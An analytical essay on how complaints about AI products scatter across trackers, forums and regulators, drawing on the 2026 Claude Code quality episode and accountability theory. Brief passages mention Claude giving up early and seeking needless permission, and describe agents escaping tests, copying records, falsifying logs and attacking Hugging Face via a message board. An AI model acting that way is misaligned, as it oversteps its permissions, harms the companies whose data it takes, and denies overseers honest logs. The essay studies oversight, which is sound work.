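
In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

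1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users had complained that the tool took so long to think that it seemed to freeze.
2. On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made this happen at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had been doing things.
3. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its comments very short, which made its code worse.

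Each change affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how the problems people saw varied with the date and the features they used. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not reproduce the problems. Some of its staff were not using the public version of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments hid the second fault from them.

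VentureBeat reported that the complaints, and theories about their cause, spread across GitHub, X and Reddit. Some users accused Anthropic of saving computing power by selling them a weaker product at the same price, which the company denied. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) gave another explanation, that people get used to a model that once seemed magical and start to notice its mistakes. It is hard to tell from forum posts which explanation is right, because users post the same complaints whether the answers got worse or their expectations rose.

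Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, backed her complaint with data, which most complainers can't do. TechRadar reports that she analysed more than 6,800 of her team's coding sessions in a GitHub issue. She found that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files, and more often gave up early or asked for needless permission. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the issue to 2 April and counts 293 comments on it within days. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied there and copied his reply to a Hacker News thread, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*.

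Cherny thought Laurenzo had misread part of the data. He said Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Laurenzo was right that something was wrong, and the faults Anthropic later admitted did involve reasoning. But she dated the decline to late February, before any of the three changes, so her explanation was not fully correct. Although she was an expert with thousands of logs, she could see only her own side of the system.

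The table shows how long the faults in the two companies' accounts lasted.

| Fault | Who was affected | Began | Main fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sycophancy | Users on the updated GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude: misdirected requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | Some users of three models | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
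| Claude Code: less reasoning | Users who kept the default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Users who returned to idle sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: short comments | Users of three models | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Scattered complaints help explain why Anthropic took so long to find the misdirected requests, but not why the reduced reasoning lasted 34 days. Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed, and users soon began saying that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company had made the change in response to other users' complaints. It believed medium was the better default, so it first tried to make the setting easier to find. Merging reports better would not have ended this disagreement about what customers wanted.

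LeadDev quotes a software executive who welcomed Anthropic's account but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change. By then some users had lost patience, and Fortune (2026) reports that they felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. In a Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one user asked why the extra quality checks that Anthropic had promised in September 2025 had missed these faults. Anthropic's April account doesn't mention the earlier promises. In it, the company credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible, and promises to explain product decisions in central threads on GitHub.

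### Why people use several forums at once

*No Community Can Do Everything* (TeBlunthuis, Kiene and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why people don't all complain in one place, even though that would be simpler for developers. The researchers used comment data to find groups of subreddits with similar users, then interviewed 20 people who were active in several subreddits from the same group. The subreddits' topics included rock climbing, roller coasters, vintage audio and dating in middle age.

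People wanted three things from these communities: specific information, the company of people like themselves, and the largest possible audience. The more a community offers one, the less it can usually offer the others. A beginner's question about climbing shoes might get lots of attention in a subreddit with 900,000 members and a much better answer in one for serious climbers. So people use both, and the overlap is useful to them even though it looks wasteful from outside.

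In *Science, AskScience, and BadScience*, Hessel, Tan and Lee (2016) studied years of posts and comments in closely related subreddits. For several kinds of related pair, people who tried the newer community were more active in the original one than similar people who did not. A new forum therefore doesn't necessarily take activity away from an old one. The study can't establish that trying the newer community made anyone more active, though, since the most enthusiastic users may do more of everything.

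AI users seem to have similar reasons for reporting in different places. A programmer who wants a bug fixed has good reason to use the tracker, where an engineer might read a log. Someone who fears that a chatbot is harming a relative may prefer a small group that won't laugh at her, and a customer who thinks the company is ignoring him may go to X for the audience. Forcing them all into the tracker would probably silence the worried relative and annoy the customer. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues interviewed hobbyists who had been active for at least a year, and did not ask about complaints. A person who reports one fault and never returns may choose a forum simply because it came up first in a search.

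### Flags, volunteers and noticeboards

Online platforms often divide complaints by giving users a button to flag a post. In *What Is a Flag For?* (2016), Crawford and Gillespie argue that a flag lets people object but gives them very little room to say why. It also leaves no public record of the disagreement, so other users can't tell how many people objected or how the platform judged their reasons. The platform can point to the flags to justify whatever it decides. A thumbs-down in a chatbot has much the same limits, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that thumbs-ups can also be misleading, even in large numbers.

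A forum thread preserves the reasons, but someone has to maintain it. *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online* (Matias, 2019) draws on data from more than 52,000 subreddits and over a dozen interviews. It finds that Reddit's moderators answer to the platform, to their community's members and to each other at the same time. When a moderator of a subreddit about an AI product gathers 40 complaints into one thread, she may be pleasing members who were tired of seeing the subject. She doesn't answer to the AI developer and has no duty to tell it anything. The volunteer who cleaned OpenAI's agents off the German wiki was in a similar position, since deleting the pages solved his site's problem without informing anyone else.

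Some social networks, such as Mastodon, are made up of separately run servers, each with its own moderators. If a Mastodon user reports a post from another server, the report goes to the moderators of her own server, and she can choose to send a copy to the other one. Her own moderators can hide the author from their users, but only the other server can close his account. If she doesn't send the copy, the moderators who could close it may never hear of the complaint. AI developers have the same difficulty with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but their reporting forms have no option to send a copy to the other companies.

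Wikipedia's editors take disputes to public noticeboards, each for a certain kind of problem. Its policy on consensus discourages them from raising essentially the same issue on several boards in the hope of a better answer. If there really are several issues, an editor may raise each on the appropriate board, and should normally link to the other discussions. This is a sensible compromise, and Halden's engineer could have followed it by reporting the agent to the safety team and the false form to compliance, mentioning the other report in each. It works less well for someone who needs to remain anonymous, because the link would connect her to both reports.

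Wikipedia's rule also relies on the boards being fair. An editor who loses on one noticeboard has at least had a public hearing before people who mostly have no stake in the result. When a bot closes a customer's report to an AI company after three days, the customer has had no such hearing, and it would be unreasonable to accuse him of shopping around if he then tries Reddit.

### How far this applies to AI developers

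These studies suggest that separate forums let more people speak, in places where they feel comfortable, and make it harder for one moderator to suppress a complaint. But they also suggest that separate forums leave each group with only part of the evidence and make it easy for everyone to assume that someone else has told the company.

AI developers differ from most forum communities in two ways. First, the company holds nearly all the information needed to judge a complaint. Anyone can see in a Wikipedia page's history who changed what, but a subreddit moderator can't look up which server produced a bad answer or whether an agent really opened a folder, and can't fix either problem. Second, the company is also the subject of the complaint. Anthropic's staff write the rules for closing reports on its tracker, including reports that accuse the company of making its product worse.

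This makes it a bad idea to move all discussion to a place the developer controls, even though that would be the easiest way to combine reports. It would be better to leave the discussions where they are and connect the records. In April 2026, Cherny asked people complaining in public to run Claude Code's feedback command and, if they wished, to post the ID it produced. An engineer can then find the right log, the user decides what the company may see, and the discussion remains public. A developer could add the product version automatically and keep a public list of known faults that shows how many people have reported each one. Duplicate reports should stay open for comments until someone fixes the fault.

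Complaints about safety need a further rule. A bot should never close a report that alleges harm or an agent exceeding its permissions until a person has read it. The number of people who report a fault is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. According to azkore's analysis, ten thumbs-ups protect a report on the Claude Code tracker from automatic closure for inactivity. Votes are a reasonable way to rank annoyances, but a single user might be the only person to notice an agent copying passwords, and her report could be closed for inactivity if nobody voted for it.

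It is uncertain how much of this would work, because most of the studies observe what people already do and can't separate the effect of a forum's rules from that of its users. But experiments on live forums are possible. In one run by Matias, a science subreddit displayed its rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions, and newcomers to those discussions were more likely to follow them. GitHub or a developer could show suggested duplicates to a random half of the people filing reports, then compare how many in each half gave up, how much new detail they added and how soon an engineer found the cause.

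Serious safety reports are too rare for that design. A developer could instead let an outside auditor plant harmless test reports, each describing part of the same invented incident, on the tracker, through the feedback button and on an independent forum. The staff who handle the reports would not know about the test. The auditor could then measure how long the parts took to reach one person, and how many never did.

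## Theory: what changes when there are many recipients

An auditor who plants test reports can find out whether scattered evidence reaches one person, but not whether that person can make the developer answer for what the evidence shows. Political scientists have long studied this second problem as one of accountability. They mostly had government agencies in mind, but their arguments apply fairly well to a company that answers to several offices at once.

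### Holding a developer to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a journalist or a boss, so "recipient" is a clearer word for it.

The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the recipient. An ombudsman, for example, may only expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it. But some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because a company can publish a document without any particular recipient examining it. He excludes consultation as well, because accountability concerns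 what an actor has already done. An engineer who argues against a release in a launch meeting is therefore contributing to a decision, not holding anyone to account. OpenAI's review of safety concerns is also closer to consultation, because the reviewers don't have to determine whether a decision was right.

The table applies Bovens's tests to four recipients.

| Recipient and actor | Does the actor have to explain? | Can the recipient ask questions? | Can it pass judgement? | What consequences are possible? |
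|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance office, about a manager | Yes | Yes, in interviews | Yes | Discipline |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, about a developer | Yes, briefly, after a critical safety incident | Yes, but the developer need not amend its report | Yes, when it reviews the report | A penalty, if the Attorney General seeks one |
| Embedded evaluator, about a developer | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes | Bad publicity |
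| Public forum, about a developer | No | Yes, but nobody has to answer | Yes | Bad publicity and lost customers |

The compliance office does best, but only because the actor in that row is a manager. The office could fail every test if the complaint is about the chief executive, who may be able to overrule it. An employee therefore needs to know both whether a recipient accepts reports and whom it can hold to account.

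The evaluator is a borderline case. Bovens accepts voluntary audits as accountability, but says the actor must not be free to give any account it likes. A developer that chooses the scope and dates of an inquiry has some of that freedom. The public forum falls short because the developer has no obligation to explain itself there. Anthropic eventually explained why Claude Code had got worse, but its users had no right to an explanation.

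A recipient that fails some of the tests can still help one that passes them. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives the example of voters, who can remove a politician but often know little, and the media, who know more but lack that power. In the fictional Halden case, the office worker's thread can't force the developer to do anything, but it could help a regulator that can compel the developer to act.

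### Many eyes and many hands

Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to several recipients that want different information and judge it by different standards. After Halden's agent copied the freight company's records, a data protection authority would ask whether the records were safe, California officials would ask whether anyone was hurt, and an evaluator would ask whether the agent tends to break out of tests. California officials could clear Halden while the evaluator condemned it, and both could be correct.

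Recipients face the reverse difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. At Halden, a contractor added a dangerous instruction, a manager signed a false form, someone left the practice network open to the internet, and someone else decided to pay contractors a bonus for completing tasks. The break-in might not have happened without all four.

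Bovens lists four ways to assign responsibility. A recipient can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member equally, or each person according to what he or she did. Fining Halden would be quickest, because the regulator wouldn't have to establish who did what. Judging each person separately would be fairest, but nearly all the evidence is in Halden's files.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts penalties for organisations but objects to holding only the organisation responsible. Its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused, and the penalty still hurts some of them. He thinks investigators can find more individual responsibility than they usually do if they describe the failure narrowly enough. At Halden, for example, nobody caused the general problem of escaping agents, but one identifiable person signed the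 form. An executive can't escape blame just because she didn't foresee that particular signature, since people in large organisations often skip checks and she should have planned for that.

Even so, the harm is often greater than the sum of the individual faults. Thompson therefore wants investigators to separate personal mistakes from faults in the organisation's design, and then to make named people responsible for overseeing the design in future. He criticises the September 11 commission for avoiding individual blame. It wrote that "information was not shared", which left reformers unable to tell whose job needed to change.

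Thompson's remedy would suit the case of the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face. Staff found the board before the attack, but the news didn't reach the leaders who handled incidents. An investigator following Thompson would ask whose job it was to tell them. If it was nobody's job, OpenAI should have given someone that duty and enough authority to stop a test. As Thompson admits, this solves the problem of many hands by adding another person, though one with a clearly defined task.

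### Incompatible demands

A recipient can also make an organisation worse by asking for something that conflicts with what others want. *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) distinguishes five things people mean by accountability. Roughly, they are transparency (revealing what the organisation did), liability (facing consequences for it), controllability (obeying those in charge), responsibility (following the rules) and responsiveness (meeting the needs of the people it serves). After the break-in, the police might ask Halden to keep quiet while they investigate, but the freight company's customers would want to know immediately, so Halden couldn't satisfy both.

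Koppell studied ICANN, which administers the internet's address directory and was heavily criticised in its first four years. He argues that an organisation with conflicting obligations may alternate between pleasing its overseers and pleasing its customers until both are dissatisfied. He calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder".

OpenAI faces some of the same pressures over its reports to the police. Critics blamed the company for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and a Brazilian farmer's lawyer objected to how it reported his client. But so far OpenAI has only become more willing to report. It would fit Koppell's description better if it became more reluctant after a notorious false accusation, then more willing again after the next attack.

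The evidence from government points to milder problems than Koppell's term suggests. Schillemans and Bovens (2011), in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, studied five Dutch agencies that answered to both a supervisory board and a ministry. They looked for seven harms that other scholars had predicted, including high costs, blame-shifting and paralysis, and found mostly moderate problems. One staff member complained that some documents came round three times, and one ministry blamed a board for a failure that an official later admitted was not the board's fault. But the agencies were not paralysed, because the ministry won whenever it disagreed with a board.

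That last finding makes the study less reassuring for AI developers. California can't overrule the European AI Office, and an evaluator can't overrule either, so a developer that receives incompatible instructions may have nobody to decide between them.

More recent work suggests that conflicting demands do more harm than the number of recipients alone. *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022) gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic hypothetical scenarios. Multiple recipients and conflicting demands both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect. In *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021), heads of government agencies in seven countries also described conflicting demands as a major challenge. If this applies to companies, New York's incident law will add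 little difficulty beyond its shorter deadline, because it defines incidents much as California's does. A single office that sought both complete candour and grounds for a large fine could cause more difficulty.

### Choosing a recipient, or leaving

In law, forum shopping means choosing the court most likely to rule in one's favour. Someone with a concern about AI can do something similar by taking it to a regulator after the compliance office has rejected it. The second report wastes time if the first investigation was fair and thorough, but it may be the only way to get an honest answer if the compliance office was protecting an executive.

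Developers can also choose among recipients. Schillemans and Bovens explain that an organisation with several overseers can favour the most sympathetic ones, form alliances with them, and respond to pressure by adding more. They quote the political scientist Robert Keohane, who observed that adding overseers can be a clever way to erode accountability, since openly rejecting it looks bad. In the Dutch agencies, boards sometimes acted as the agency's ambassadors, but this gave the agency extra freedom only when the ministry allowed it.

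OpenAI selected its four embedded evaluators and negotiated terms with them. This is consistent with shopping for lenient evaluators, but also with wanting several kinds of expertise. Repeatedly replacing critical evaluators with more lenient ones would be stronger evidence of shopping. Choosing a label for an event, as OpenAI did with the German wiki, can be another way to choose who hears about it.

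In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared complaining, which he called "voice", with leaving, which he called "exit". Departures show a company that something is wrong, and complaints can also show what it is. Complaints carry more weight when customers can leave, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the company stops hearing their complaints. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers most likely to demand improvements had switched to lorries and the government covered the railways' losses.

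A coding tool could lose its best critics in the same way. If 50 expert programmers move to a competitor, the company barely notices the lost subscriptions, but it may lose most of its useful bug reports. Resignations can have a similar effect, though an employee who publishes her reasons as she leaves uses exit and voice together. Moving from the company's tracker to Reddit is a partial exit, because the user keeps the product but stops telling its maker what is wrong.

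### Overlapping authority

The work of the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom gives a reason to hesitate before sending every report to one office, as many people would do for simplicity. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues argued in 1961 that the many overlapping governments in American metropolitan areas were not necessarily the mess that reformers saw. Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that managed shared natural resources for themselves. The Ostroms called a system polycentric when several centres of authority have overlapping responsibilities and adjust to one another. These centres can try different rules, use local knowledge and compete, and people have somewhere else to go if one fails.

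Large online platforms have some of these features. Reddit's volunteer moderators run their own communities, but the company can overrule them, and users can report abusive moderators to it. On Wikipedia, the community can remove the powers of an administrator who abuses them. Good ideas can also spread from communities to the company. Many Reddit communities adopted the same automated moderation tool before the company made it available to all of them. But moderators often lack a formal way to communicate, so they sometimes build the same tool separately.

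Business users of an AI agent may have similar layers above them. An employee might tell her IT department that the agent has opened a forbidden folder. The department then decides whether to tell the developer, which decides whether to tell the state. If she can report only to the layer immediately above her, any layer can stop the report. Overlapping authority would let her also report directly to the developer.

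Overlapping oversight can also bring in different values. The Dutch parliament had ordered the Forest Authority to leave a nature reserve undisturbed, and animals there died in cold winters. Members of parliament attacked the agency over the deaths, while its board accepted the policy and urged the agency to explain it better. A single overseer might have pursued only one of these concerns.

### Two illustrations: splitting and copying

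Having several recipients can help or hurt, depending largely on whether each gets a different part of the evidence or all of it. The numbers in both examples are invented.

Suppose 12 people report the same fault, and a developer has four channels, each of which escalates a fault after five reports. If the reports are evenly spread, every channel has three and nothing happens. A single shared channel would have escalated the fault at the fifth report, with seven more to come. In general, if there are *k* channels and each escalates at *t* reports, an even split can hide this many:

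Hidden reports = *k* × (*t* − 1) = 4 × (5 − 1) = 16

By the seventeenth report, at least one channel must have reached five. An even split is the worst case, though. If each of the 12 people picked a channel at random, at least one channel would reach five about 60% of the time. The developer could also lower the threshold to three, but it would then escalate trivial faults more often.

Now suppose there are three recipients, each of which misses 30% of the reports it gets. If a report goes to only one of them, the chance that nobody catches it is 30%, however many other recipients exist. If all three get a copy and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is much smaller:

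0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Splitting the evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose someone needs three pieces of evidence to understand the matter, such as the agent's log, the false form and the victim's records, and each piece goes to a different recipient. The chance that all three recipients notice their piece is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Splitting therefore fails about 66% of the time, even if the recipients later share everything they notice, while copying everything to the same three recipients fails 2.7% of the time.

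Schillemans and Bovens trace the case for redundancy to Martin Landau, who argued in 1969 that people can build a reliable system from unreliable parts. This works only if the parts fail independently, and recipients often miss the same things. For example, they may all rely on the developer's summary, or on logs that an agent has falsified. In the table, each recipient's total miss rate stays at 30%, but some reports are assumed to be of a kind that none of them would recognise.

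| Reports that nobody would recognise | Missed with one recipient | Missed with two copies | Missed with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the shared blind spot covers 20% of reports, the third copy lowers the miss rate by only about one percentage point. A recipient with its own source of evidence, such as the victim's logs, would be better than another recipient who reads the same summary.

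Copying can also make each recipient less careful. If all three think that the others will deal with a report, the problem of many hands affects the recipients too. Copying would lose its whole benefit if each recipient's miss rate rose from 30% to about 67%. That is a large increase, but easy to imagine in an office that treats its copy as "for information only".

False alarms also increase with more recipients. If each recipient wrongly acts on 5% of unfounded reports, the chance that at least one of three acts on a given unfounded report is about 14%. That is tolerable if acting means checking a server log, but not if it means arresting someone. Sending copies of a report to more recipients also increases the risk of leaks, as would a shared hub for flaw reports.

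### Predictions that evidence could refute

Bovens's test is a definition, so no evidence can refute it. But it suggests a prediction about how developers behave, and the other theories make predictions too.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bovens on consequences | Developers explain themselves more fully to recipients that can cause them trouble | Explanations are just as prompt and complete when the recipient has no power |
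| Thompson on many hands | Companies lose fewer related reports if a named person must connect them | Test reports get lost equally often with and without such a person |
| Koppell on incompatible demands | Conflicting demands cause delays and reversals | Developers act just as quickly and consistently when demands conflict |
| Forum shopping | Developers with a choice prefer the more lenient recipient | They choose strict recipients as often as lenient ones |
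| Hirschman on exit | When a good rival appears, detailed complaints fall faster than the number of users | Detailed complaints fall no faster than the number of users |
| The Ostroms on overlap | A second recipient often catches what the first missed | It almost never finds anything new |

Some of these would be hard to test fairly because powerful recipients tend to handle the most serious incidents, which deserve fuller explanations anyway. A researcher would have to compare similar incidents that went to recipients with different powers.

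The predictions about copying are easier to test, because an auditor could send some planted reports to one recipient and others to three. Suppose each recipient alone misses 30% of reports. If all three miss the same report only about 3% of the time, their mistakes are close to independent. If that happens 20% of the time, the auditor should compare the reports that all three missed. Reports of the same type would suggest a shared blind spot, which more varied evidence would help with. Unrelated reports would suggest that the recipients are leaving the work to each other, especially if each misses more than it did alone. In that case, putting a named person in charge of each case would help.
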